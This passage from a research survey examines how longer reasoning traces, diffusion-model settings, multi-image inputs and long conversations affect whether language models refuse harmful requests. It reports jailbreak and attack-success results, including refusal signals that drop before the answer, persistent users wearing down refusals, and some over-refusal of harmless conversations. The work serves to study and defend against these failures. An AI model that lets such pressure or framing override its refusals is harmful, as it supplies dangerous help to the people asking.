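Five multimodal models without reasoning training showed a similar pattern. The models either answered at once or first described the image in up to 500 tokens. The table shows their accuracy on the altered pictures. The last two models chose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracy is not comparable with that of the first three.

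| Model | Encoder trained on altered images | Immediate answer | Description first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Yes, lightly | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Yes, heavily | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | No | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | No | 13.0% | 18.0% |

Only the two models with specially trained encoders had statistically significant gains, but the difference between them and the rest is modest. LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.5 points and FARE-LLaVA-1.5 gained 9.5.

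For refusals, this limit would mean that a model that misidentifies a pictured weapon as something harmless will not start refusing just because its reasoning trace is longer. The limit matters less for ordinary, clear photographs that the model can identify correctly, and it does not apply if the harm is in the text. McDonald and colleagues tested only harmless images, so applying their result to harmful requests is an inference.

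### A refusal score for every token

The experiments so far treat the trace as a single block. To see what happens inside it, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. At each token, the activations form a list of numbers h. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

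refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, some containing refusals of harmful requests and others containing normal replies to ordinary requests. It classified more than 95% of new examples correctly. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace.

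In poorly aligned text-only models, such as the smaller R1 models, the score rose as the trace began and stayed about as high as in better-aligned models through most of the thinking. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, where the model closes its trace and moves to the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

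The researchers traced the drop to a few attention heads that lowered the score. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. They also fine-tuned two models on the 700 training examples with the largest drops. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, attack success on one benchmark fell from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set of about 40,000 examples. Since so little training was enough, the model could probably already recognise harmful requests.

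However, the probe may detect harmful topics rather than an intention to refuse, because its refusal examples came from harmful requests and its other examples from harmless conversations. A high score during the trace would then mean only that the model was processing harmful subject matter. The SafeChain results give some reason to suspect this, since about 95% of the R1 models' unsafe answers on StrongReject followed an unsafe trace. If the models had intended to refuse until the last few tokens, more of the unsafe answers should have followed safe traces.

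The multimodal models in the previous section match the cliff pattern more closely on one benchmark, FigStep, where most safe traces led to unsafe answers. Applying the probe to those models would show whether their refusal scores also drop at the end of the trace.

### Where the trace settles the outcome

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) located the decision to refuse without using a probe. They gave four text-only reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, generated five traces for each request and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers to the same request varied much less when they came from the same trace. Whether a model refuses therefore sometimes depends on the trace as well as the prompt.

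Next, they selected requests for which some traces reliably led to refusal and others reliably led to compliance. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and let the model write the rest ten times from each point. If all ten continuations end the same way, the text up to that point has already settled the outcome.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first few sentences of the reasoning trace, and often the first alone, usually determined whether the model refused or complied. For a request about identity theft, an opening that treated the question as the model's own puzzle led to an average compliance score of 0.98 out of 1, while one that described the request as coming from someone else led to a score of 0. The same openings had a similar effect on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same larger model.

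In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually. OpenAI trained this model to reason about its safety rules in the trace, which may explain the difference, although the two models also differ in many other ways. These results apply only to the 32 requests selected for each model, which exclude requests that the model always refuses or always answers.

The model may decide whether to refuse in the first few sentences of its trace, which could explain why the token budget made so little difference to refusals in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. Even their smallest budget of 100 tokens left room for those sentences, so raising it to 16,000 would seldom change the result. The empty trace in SafeChain removed the opening, and the short one replaced it with a fixed sentence, which may be why both had such large effects. If so, the opening of the trace matters in much the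 same way as the first words of an answer do under shallow alignment.

It is less clear how an early decision fits with a sharp drop in the refusal score at the end. Both studies include R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation. The opening may determine whether the drop occurs later, in which case the outcome would be predictable long before the score changes. Alternatively, the score may mainly reflect the topic. Probing traces with different openings and outcomes would help to decide between these explanations, because the refusal score should differ early if it tracks the decision.

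### A sudden drop or a gradual decline

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), a paper mainly about an attack, reports that the refusal signal gradually weakens as the reasoning trace gets longer. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found a signal that stayed strong until the trace was nearly over.

If the refusal score declines gradually, each extra stretch of thinking adds some risk, so limiting the length of the trace should help. If the score drops suddenly when the model moves from thinking to answering, a safety check at that point could work for a trace of any length. A monitor that sampled the score halfway through would find a warning sign of the gradual decline but could miss the sudden drop.

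Length may matter even if the drop is sudden. When Yin and colleagues cut the thinking short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. The signal could also fade slowly on some requests and collapse at the end on others. The refusal-cliff plots rescale every trace to run from 0 to 100, so they do not show whether the score at a given point is lower in a 10,000-token trace than in a 500-token one.

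### Results in recent system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The Claude Opus 5 card reports a high rate of harmless responses to such requests, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. These results compare different models, so they do not isolate the effect of thinking effort.

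OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 lists jailbreak results separately for a version that thinks before answering and an "instant" version. The thinking version did better than the GPT-5.1 thinking version. The instant version did worse than the GPT-5.1 instant version, partly because of grading errors. The thinking and instant versions are different models, so a gap between them could come from training instead of thinking.

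The previous section's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off comes closest to testing how thinking effort affects multimodal models' responses to harmful requests. It found no clear difference. A system card could provide much better evidence by reporting results for the same harmful requests at each effort setting, with and without images.

### When longer thinking makes a model safer

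According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can respond safely under attack only if it can distinguish instructions from other text, a safety rule covers the case, the model has access to that rule, and it can apply the rule to an unfamiliar request. They claim that extra thinking helps only with applying the rule. This fits the text-only results, where gains were clearest in tests with an explicit instruction to follow. It also explains why the benefit is less reliable for harmful requests, where the rules are often vague. Requests whose intent must be pieced together from several parts may be an exception (see "Requests spread over several images, turns or tool calls").

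How a model has learned to use its reasoning trace probably matters more than the trace's length. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye et al., 2025) fine-tuned four text-only reasoning models on safe responses with different kinds of reasoning. The table shows attack success averaged over the four models and three types of harmful request.

| Reasoning in the training examples | Average attack success |
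|---|---|
| No further training | 58.8% |
| Copied from DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% |
| Long, written to avoid known faults | 5.7% |
| Short | 6.8% |
| Fixed checklist of harm categories | 4.2% |
| None, only a refusal | 31.5% |

Short reasoning and a checklist worked about as well as long reasoning. Copying DeepSeek-R1's safe responses worked poorly, largely because many traces rejected the harmful request but wavered over details around it, such as whether to play a role the user had assigned. In one model, removing the other faulty examples did not help, but also removing the wavering ones reduced attack success from 45% to 21%. The average attack success after training on refusals alone covers a wide range, from 1.3% for Qwen3-14B to 63.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

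Longer thinking is most likely to improve safety when the model has a clear rule, reads the input correctly and has learned to check the request in its trace, and when only the final answer can do harm. It is most likely to reduce safety when users can read the trace or the model can use tools while writing it, because each extra passage is another chance for something harmful to appear. The R1 models show a further risk, which is that a model with poor safety training may refuse almost everything if it answers at once but much less if it reasons first.

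Most of this evidence comes from small open models and text-only requests. The image results suggest that extra thinking will help less when the model misreads the picture, but a direct test would have to vary the thinking budget on harmful requests with images. The test should include both an empty trace and a forced long one, because the SafeChain models were least safe at a length between the two.

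## Generation length and denoising steps in diffusion language models

The operator of a diffusion language model chooses the response length in advance, so researchers can test its effect on safety directly. *TrustLDM* tested this on LLaDA, an open text-only diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose from about 1% at 256 tokens to 14% at 1,024. If the risk per token had stayed constant, four times as much text would have raised the rate to only about 4%, so the longer setting may have changed more than the amount of text.

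### How a diffusion model fills in a response

The operator sets a length, such as 256 tokens, and the software places that many mask tokens after the prompt. At each denoising step, the model predicts a token for every masked position, using the prompt and all the tokens filled in so far, including any that come later in the text. The software keeps some of these predictions, often the most probable ones, and leaves the other positions masked. In the standard design, the tokens it keeps don't change in later steps.

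A diffusion language model that fills in a response of L tokens over S steps adds L/S tokens per step on average. For a 256-token response, it fills in one token at a time with 256 steps and four at a time with 64. Tokens filled in during the same step can clash because the model predicts each one independently of the others. Adding steps therefore increases computation without lengthening the response. *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (Rossi, Cirò and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models normally use the preset length and number of steps however short the answer needs to be.

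The preset length is only an upper limit on the text, because the model fills unused positions with end-of-response markers. *Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger limit could make LLaDA write less. When asked for a short computer program, LLaDA wrote it with a limit of 128 tokens, but with 1,024 it wrote only "Sure," and filled the rest with end markers. The paper traces this to training that used the same marker both to end a response and to pad it. The model learned to predict the marker at late positions, and once it appears there, the model is more likely to predict it at earlier positions too.

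Block decoding reduces the problem by splitting the response into blocks and completing each one before starting the next. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a version of LLaDA with the usual padding and gave it maths problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Its answers averaged 1.4 tokens with a single block and 305 tokens with 16 blocks. But the later blocks are still present as masks while the model fills in the first, so a longer preset length can affect a response from its first word.

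### Attack success at four lengths

*TrustLDM* used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 50 from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. The length test's results at 256 tokens are identical to the paper's results for LLaDA, so the test probably covered only that model. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over six orders of filling in the masks, next to the rate that the exposure formula predicts from the 256-token result.

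| Preset length | JailbreakBench, observed | Exposure only | AdvBench, observed | Exposure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 256 | 1% | starting point | 3% | starting point |
| 512 | 7% | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 14% | 4% | 13% | 11% |

On JailbreakBench, the observed rate at 1,024 tokens is more than three times the 3.9% that exposure alone predicts (1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴). Pooling requests with different risks can't explain the excess, since it would pull the total below the exposure curve. On AdvBench, the gap between the observed and predicted rates is only about one request in 50, so exposure could explain nearly all of the rise.

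Block size had little effect. Changing it from 16 to 128 tokens left attack success on plain requests between 1% and 4%. The order in which the masks were filled also had little effect at 256 tokens but a large effect at 1,024, as the JailbreakBench results show.

| Order of filling in | 128 tokens | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 1% | 2% | 9% | 22% |
| Largest lead over the second choice first | 0% | 1% | 4% | 19% |
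| Least uncertain position first | 1% | 1% | 8% | 17% |
| Random | 0% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| Left to right | 1% | 2% | 11% | 5% |
| Right to left | 0% | 0% | 3% | 2% |

The left-to-right order, which is closest to how an ordinary language model generates text, was least safe at 512 tokens. The fall in unsafe output beyond that length probably reflects worse writing. In one left-to-right example at 1,024 tokens, LLaDA kept repeating a garbled sentence.

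The same decline appeared when the researchers placed misleading text around the response before the model filled it in. With a few sentences after the response, attack success on JailbreakBench rose from 30% at 128 tokens to 71% at 512, then fell to 38% at 1,024. With text on both sides, attack success peaked at 88% at 256 tokens and ended at 41%. The researchers attribute these drops largely to repetitive or meaningless output. Incoherent output may also have hidden some failures on plain requests, in which case the 14% understates how far refusal had weakened.

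These tests also make it unlikely that the rates were low at short lengths because the responses were too short to contain anything harmful. With text on both sides, the judge found harm in at least 74% of the 128-token responses.

### Limits of the exposure comparison

The exposure formula assumes that the first 256 tokens of a long response carry the same risk as a 256-token response. This holds for a left-to-right model when only the token limit changes. In a diffusion model, the preset length can alter every part of the response, and later tokens can influence earlier ones. If the longer setting made LLaDA less likely to refuse from the start, the total risk would exceed the formula's prediction even if risk did not rise along the response. Comparing the first 256 tokens of short and long responses would help to distinguish this effect from a rise in risk along the response.

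The number of tokens committed per step may also have changed. *TrustLDM* used 256 steps by default and gives no other step count for the length test. If the step count stayed at 256, LLaDA committed one token per step when generating 256 tokens but four per step when generating 1,024. This would also help explain the garbled text in the left-to-right order, where the tokens committed together are neighbours.

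Results from another paper suggest that the number of tokens generated per step could affect refusals. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) also sent LLaDA the plain JailbreakBench requests and used GPT-4o as a judge. They generated 128 tokens in 32 steps, or four tokens per step. Attack success was 15%, compared with 0.5% at the same length in *TrustLDM*. The two papers may differ in other settings, and Dream, another text-only diffusion model, had 0% attack success in both. But if four tokens per step can produce a rate of 15% at 128 tokens, the 14% at 1,024 tokens may have little to do with length. A cleaner test would increase the number of steps in proportion to the length.

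The starting figure of 1% is also uncertain. It comes from six harmful answers in 600 responses to only 100 requests, each tried in six orders. If all 600 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.2%, and exposure alone could produce a rate of up to 8% at 1,024 tokens. If the six orders added no information, the true rate could be as high as 5.4%, and exposure alone could produce a rate of up to 20%. The rise with preset length is clear, but the evidence that it exceeds what exposure would produce is weaker than it appears from the average rates.

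### Safety from one denoising step to the next

He and colleagues also tracked responses to jailbreak attempts during denoising. At each step, they sampled several completions and calculated the share that contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". On LLaDA and Dream, this share fell during denoising under all four attacks tested. On LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA, it fell under every attack tested except one, for which it stayed high. Early predictions sometimes contained compliant words such as "Sure" that a refusal later replaced.

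To explain this, He and colleagues assume that each step multiplies the unsafe share by some factor below 1. If the share starts at δ and the factors are α₁ to α_T, the final share is at most

δ · α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T

This suggests that extra steps would improve safety, but the analysis cannot confirm it because it followed responses through a run without varying the total number of steps. If the factor stayed at 0.95 per step, 32 steps would reduce the share to 19% of its starting value and 64 steps would reduce it to 4%. But doubling the number of steps also halves the amount of text that each step fills in. If safety depends on how much of the response is complete, each factor would move closer to 1, and 64 steps would also leave 19%.

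The phrase list is also a crude measure. It classified 29% of LLaDA's finished answers to plain JailbreakBench requests as unsafe, while GPT-4o classified 15% as unsafe. Some of the decline during denoising could reflect refusals becoming complete enough to match a phrase.

In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) measured how closely LLaDA's activations matched a direction associated with harmful requests. In the first block of the response, the match was weak early in denoising and grew stronger towards the end. In successful jailbreaks, 80% of the tokens that exceeded a risk threshold when committed still exceeded it 32 steps later, and 72% still did after 96 steps.

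In failed jailbreaks, 64% and 60% of such tokens stayed above the threshold. A high score therefore does not mean that the answer is harmful. It may partly reflect the topic, since a refusal can name the harmful activity it declines. This could reconcile the two studies, because a response can become more clearly a refusal while its activations still reflect a harmful subject. However, the scores persist after tokens are committed, which suggests that further steps do little to correct harmful text already in place. Any improvement during denoising has to come mainly from positions that are still masked.

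### Refusal signals that do not last

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined why LLaDA and Dream sometimes fail to refuse. They looked for refusal-related tokens among the models' top predictions at the first 16 positions of the response. They also measured persistence, the longest run of steps before commitment in which those tokens' combined probability stayed above a threshold.

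| Model and outcome | Responses with a refusal signal | Average persistence | Refusal token committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 21.3 steps | 98% |
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 7.4 steps | 4% |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 18.8 steps | 100% |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 4.9 steps | 2% |

In almost all the unsafe responses, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction for a position near the beginning, but another word replaced it before the model finalized that position. The last column adds little because most safe responses are refusals and so contain refusal words. The difference in persistence is more informative, but the threshold was low. A combined probability of about 0.6% was enough for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream, so a persistent signal could still be weak.

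Wang and colleagues also tested whether an early commitment to refuse or comply affects the outcome. Before denoising began, they placed a short refusing or complying phrase at different positions in a 128-token response. This varied the phrase's position but not when it appeared.

| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | A quarter of the way in | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
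| LLaDA base model, refusal | 86% | 8% | 35% | 35% | 42% |
| Dream base model, refusal | 66% | 11% | 36% | 49% | 60% |
| LLaDA chat model, compliance | 1% | 94% | 51% | 38% | 30% |
| Dream chat model, compliance | 2% | 74% | 20% | 5% | 5% |

The refusal phrase had the largest effect at the start of the response, but on LLaDA its effect was still large three quarters of the way through. Some of its apparent benefit could come from the judge, since Gao's tests on text responses showed that adding one refusal sentence can change a judge's verdict.

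The researchers varied the timing by committing "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step whenever one of those words was the top prediction at a masked position. Doing this in the first few steps lowered attack success, but the benefit had mostly disappeared by steps 16 to 32. Part of this decline may have occurred because refusal words were top predictions mostly in the first 8% of steps, so later interventions probably affected fewer responses.

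Fading refusal signals explain only some of the failures. Locking refusal words into the output once they had persisted for three denoising steps reduced attack success on HarmBench from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream.

### A multimodal diffusion model without images

*Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2025) found that attack success on MMaDA, a multimodal diffusion model, broadly rose and then fell as either the preset length or the number of steps increased. The requests came from AdvBench and contained only text, so the result does not show how length or steps affect safety when the input includes an image. The other experiments in this section do not show this either.

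### What carries over to left-to-right models

The rise from 1% to 14% does not transfer directly to autoregressive models, because a longer preset length can change a diffusion model's entire response, including its opening. Denoising steps also have no close equivalent in autoregressive models, since a longer reasoning trace adds text as well as computation.

The results on early commitments are more relevant. A left-to-right model commits the first tokens of a response first, so experiments on shallow alignment cannot separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of when it is committed. The results of placing phrases in LLaDA's responses suggest that both matter. An early commitment shapes the tokens committed later, and its effect is especially strong when it is at the beginning of the text.

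The short-lived refusal signals also resemble the refusal cliff in reasoning models, where a probe's refusal score is high during the reasoning trace but drops just before the answer. In both cases, a model can show signs of refusal and still comply. But the diffusion study measured the probabilities of particular words, while the probe's score was based on internal activations, so the similarity does not show that the two share a mechanism.

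Some newer diffusion models work more like left-to-right models over long responses. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma fills a 256-token canvas, adds the result to the prompt and starts another canvas (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*). Each canvas begins with random tokens instead of masks, and any token in it can change at each step. The model usually takes 12 to 16 steps per canvas, with a maximum of 48.

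This model generates a 1,024-token response as four canvases and completes the first before starting the second. Allowing more canvases therefore does not change the first 256 tokens, so the exposure formula can apply from one canvas to the next. Engels and colleagues studied the model's transparency and did not measure how often it refuses. Counting harmful answers by canvas would show whether the risk rises as a response continues, and would avoid the main problem that complicates the LLaDA results.

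## Requests spread over several images, turns or tool calls

In the diffusion experiments, the model received the whole harmful request at once. Many tests of multi-step use instead spread a request over several images, messages or tool calls, so that no single input states the harmful aim. If a model then gives a harmful answer, the cause may be its failure to infer that aim rather than the extra steps, and it might have failed in the same way in a single step.

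### Harm that appears only when images are combined

Chen and colleagues designed MIR-SafetyBench, a set of 2,676 multi-image requests, around hidden aims. Each request is worded neutrally, and the harm becomes apparent only when the model works out how the images relate to one another. Their results on this set for two pairs of models appeared in "Multimodal reasoning models compared with the models they were built from".

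Across 19 models, attack success ranged from 15.3% for GPT-5.1 to 87.6% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Two older models designed for single images had lower rates than all the open models designed for multiple images. Chen and colleagues conclude that better multi-image reasoning can make a model more vulnerable, but the trend reverses among the strongest models. Rates for Google's models fell from 64.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39.2% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They suggest that a model near the limit of its ability solves the puzzle but misses the harm, while a stronger model can solve the puzzle and recognize the harm.

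To distinguish safety from inability, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the safe responses into refusals that explained the harm, refusals without a reason, misunderstandings, and evasions, which are harmless but unhelpful answers from a model that seems to have understood the request. The table gives their figures as shares of all responses and combines the two kinds of refusal.

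| Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Misunderstanding | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5% | 2.1% | 24.9% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.6% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 87.6% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 13.2% | 1.5% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 37.2% | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 76.2% | 0.5% | 8.1% |

LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers was 39 percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-32B's, but both models refused only about 2% of the requests. LLaVA-1.5, the weaker model, looked safer because it misunderstood more requests and gave more unhelpful answers.

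The high rates partly reflect how Chen and colleagues built the benchmark. They revised each request until it drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and passed their other checks. This selection also affects their comparison with single images, which used 546 of the original harmful questions. Attack success on GPT-4o was 19.4% when one image carried the harmful content and 65.2% when several did, and all five models tested had higher rates with several images. But the multi-image versions had already succeeded against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the single-image versions followed a different benchmark's method, so the wording and selection changed along with the number of images.

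Response length does not explain why some multi-image requests received harmful responses. Among responses of at least 1,000 characters, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's harmful responses averaged 2,487 tokens and its safe ones 2,480. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, harmful responses were shorter than safe ones (639 tokens against 811).

### What attention entropy measured

Chen and colleagues also measured attention entropy, which expresses how widely a model spreads its attention:

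H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

Here p_k is the share of attention on token k. The entropy is zero if all the attention falls on one token, and ln N if it is spread evenly over N tokens. Unlike the image's share of attention, whose decline an earlier section covered, the entropy does not show where the attention goes.

In four open models, attention was more concentrated on average (lower entropy) in harmful responses to multi-image requests than in safe ones. In the two reasoning models, this difference appeared mainly in the early part of the response, roughly the reasoning trace. Single-image requests showed no clear pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models focused on solving the puzzle at the expense of safety, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

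In all four models, refusals made up less than 5% of the safe responses, and the 1,000-character minimum probably removed most of those. The "safe" group therefore consisted almost entirely of evasions and misunderstandings. Lower entropy may only distinguish responses that solved the puzzle from those that did not, in which case it would be weak evidence about why a model refuses.

### Harmful aims that a model must infer from a long text

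*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) is a text-only study, but it gives a better comparison because it presents each of 100 harmful requests both outright and in incomplete pieces that the model must combine. The study tested 15 models, some with reasoning training and some without. The final question was neutral and identical in every condition. The researchers also varied how much unrelated text from books surrounded the request.

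| Length of the input | Safe responses, aim stated outright | Safe responses, aim inferred | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 100% | 55% | 45 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% | 53 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% | 53 |

Most of the gap was present before the researchers added any text. Having to infer the aim lowered the safe share by 45 points, while 64,000 tokens of input lowered it by 5 points when the aim was explicit and 13 when it was not. The researchers varied input length, so the table does not show the effect of generation depth. The scoring was also lenient. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores, so some "safe" responses may have been partly harmful.

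The averages combine models with very different results. When the aim was split into pieces, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses fell from 91% without added text to 40% at 64,000 tokens, while Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking's rose from 44% to 60%. Gemini 3 Flash's share fell to 55% at the longest input even when requests were explicit.

To check whether models could put the pieces together, Fu and colleagues divided up harmless requests in the same way. GPT-oss-20b recovered the aim in 95% to 100% of these cases at every input length. This makes it less likely that the safe answers came from confusion, as many of LLaVA-1.5's did on the multi-image test. The check adds less about fully harmful answers, which already imply that a model has recovered the aim.

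More reasoning effort made the models safer. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safe share was 12% at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without added text, it rose from 72% to 91% and then 92%. (The paper's average for low effort across all input lengths, 27%, is slightly too low to fit these figures, so at least one of them is probably wrong.)

The reasoning traces suggest why effort helped. Fu and colleagues classified GPT-oss-20b's responses at 16,000 tokens of input.

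| Reasoning effort | Average trace, in characters | Safe | Harmful, danger not recognised | Harmful despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from cases in which the model had previously failed to recognise the danger. Extra thinking had barely changed how often open models refused plainly stated requests. It can help more when a request is split up, because the model has to work out what the user wants before it can judge the request. The effort setting may change the model's behaviour in ways other than lengthening the trace, and the classification of traces does not prove that better recognition caused the gain. Still, if more reasoning steps generally weakened safety, we would expect the opposite result.

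### Conversations that include an image

Conversations can hide an aim in a similar way, but they also add replies that a model may imitate. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) paired 2,000 harmful queries with images and turned each into conversations of two, four, six and eight turns. The table gives attack success for four of the 17 multimodal models tested and the average for all 17.

| Model | Single message | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
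|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 12.7% | 22.1% | 39.5% | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 19.0% | 33.2% | 43.7% | 44.7% | 49.1% |

About four-fifths of the average rise had occurred by the fourth turn. Between four and six turns, the average rose by only one point, and five models became slightly safer.

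The conversations differed from the single messages in more than length. Other AI models had written them in advance, including the assistant's earlier replies, and Zhu and colleagues edited conversations that contained refusals. The tested model therefore continued a conversation in which the assistant appeared to have cooperated throughout. The conversations also used several known jailbreak styles. In a separate comparison of 14 models, the content of the conversations affected attack success even though all had four turns: success averaged 49% for role-play with a relevant image and 33% for conversations with an image of random noise.

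Zhu and colleagues propose that models forget their safety rules as a conversation proceeds, that splitting a request makes its parts look harmless, and that models copy the cooperative pattern of earlier replies. They also found that attacks succeeded more often when the harmful intent appeared near the end, which they take as a sign that the safety rules were being forgotten. But if models were simply forgetting earlier messages, an aim revealed early should have been easier to miss by the end. Revealing the aim early may instead have given the model more context for recognising the purpose of later messages.

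A newer test, *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026), separates the number of turns from the information in them. It gave 16 models 195 everyday conversations of three or four turns, most illustrated with photographs. The users mean no harm, but the model has to connect earlier events with the latest question. In one conversation, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes on it. Claude Opus 5.5 handled 92.7% of the conversations safely, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct handled 2.9% safely.

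The researchers then put all of a user's messages and images into a single request. The share of safe responses rose for seven models and fell for nine, with an average change of −1.2 points, which suggests that spreading information over turns was not the main problem. However, merging the messages also removed the model's chance to warn the user along the way. Replacing the images with written descriptions helped 14 of the 16 models, so reading the evidence in the photographs was often harder than following the conversation. Because the users meant no harm, the test measured whether models notice a hazard, not whether they refuse a harmful request.

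Another way to control for length is to compare safe and unsafe conversations with the same number of turns. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of three-turn conversations about the same image that differ only in the user's intent. In some of the unsafe conversations the intent becomes harmful at the end, and in others it is harmful from the start but the later questions look innocent. The 15 models evaluated tended either to miss gradual risks or to refuse harmless conversations too often. A model that refused more often as a conversation went on would do better on the unsafe conversations and worse on the safe ones.

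### What a persistent user adds

The conversations in these benchmarks are short. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis extended text conversations to 51 replies. They tested three open models with one harmful request about medical treatment and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the original aim, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply. The table shows the share of safe replies at three points.

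| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Something about the accumulated conversation, not just the number of attempts, made the later replies less safe. A user who sent the same request in 51 new conversations would have more chances to get one harmful answer, but each first reply would still be safe 85% to 100% of the time.

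The falling safe share is not clear evidence of decay, however, because Salmani and Lewis kept each conversation going after its first harmful reply. A conversation that had already turned harmful could therefore lower the safe share at every later point. If such conversations never recovered, the chance of a still-safe Llama medical conversation turning harmful would have been about 15% per reply between the first and sixth replies, and about 1.5% per reply after that. The safe share would keep falling even though the conversations that were still safe had become less likely to fail. These figures are only illustrative, since real conversations may recover. Reporting when each conversation first produced a harmful reply would settle whether safety decays.

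In the conversations that Salmani and Lewis plot, the classifier rated a growing share of the user's messages as safe while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. The assistant's own earlier concessions may have influenced its later replies, much as a harmful opening influences the rest of a single answer. But a follow-up question that looks innocent can still pursue the user's original aim. Salmani and Lewis state that their design does not separate the effect of length from the effects of repetition, accumulated user messages or earlier replies.

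Two text-only studies give some idea of what persistence contributes, although neither involved dangerous instructions. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measured how often eight models gave in when a user repeatedly pushed a particular answer. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% for fallacious arguments and 13.2% for emotional appeals. When a model was giving the pushed answer at the last turn, it had started right after the first push in 84% of cases. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), an AI user tried to obtain essays against the scientific consensus in 540 conversations. It had succeeded in 6% of them by the first turn, 22% by the second and 26% by the third. The last two turns added about two percentage points.

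In both studies, most of the effect came early, as it did in SafeMT. In the long conversations, safety also fell more over the first six replies than over the next 45. A persistent user seems to have the most effect by challenging the first refusal, and further turns add less. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers could compare responses to a harmful request after 50 harmless exchanges with responses after 50 exchanges of pressure.

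### An extra step that made models safer

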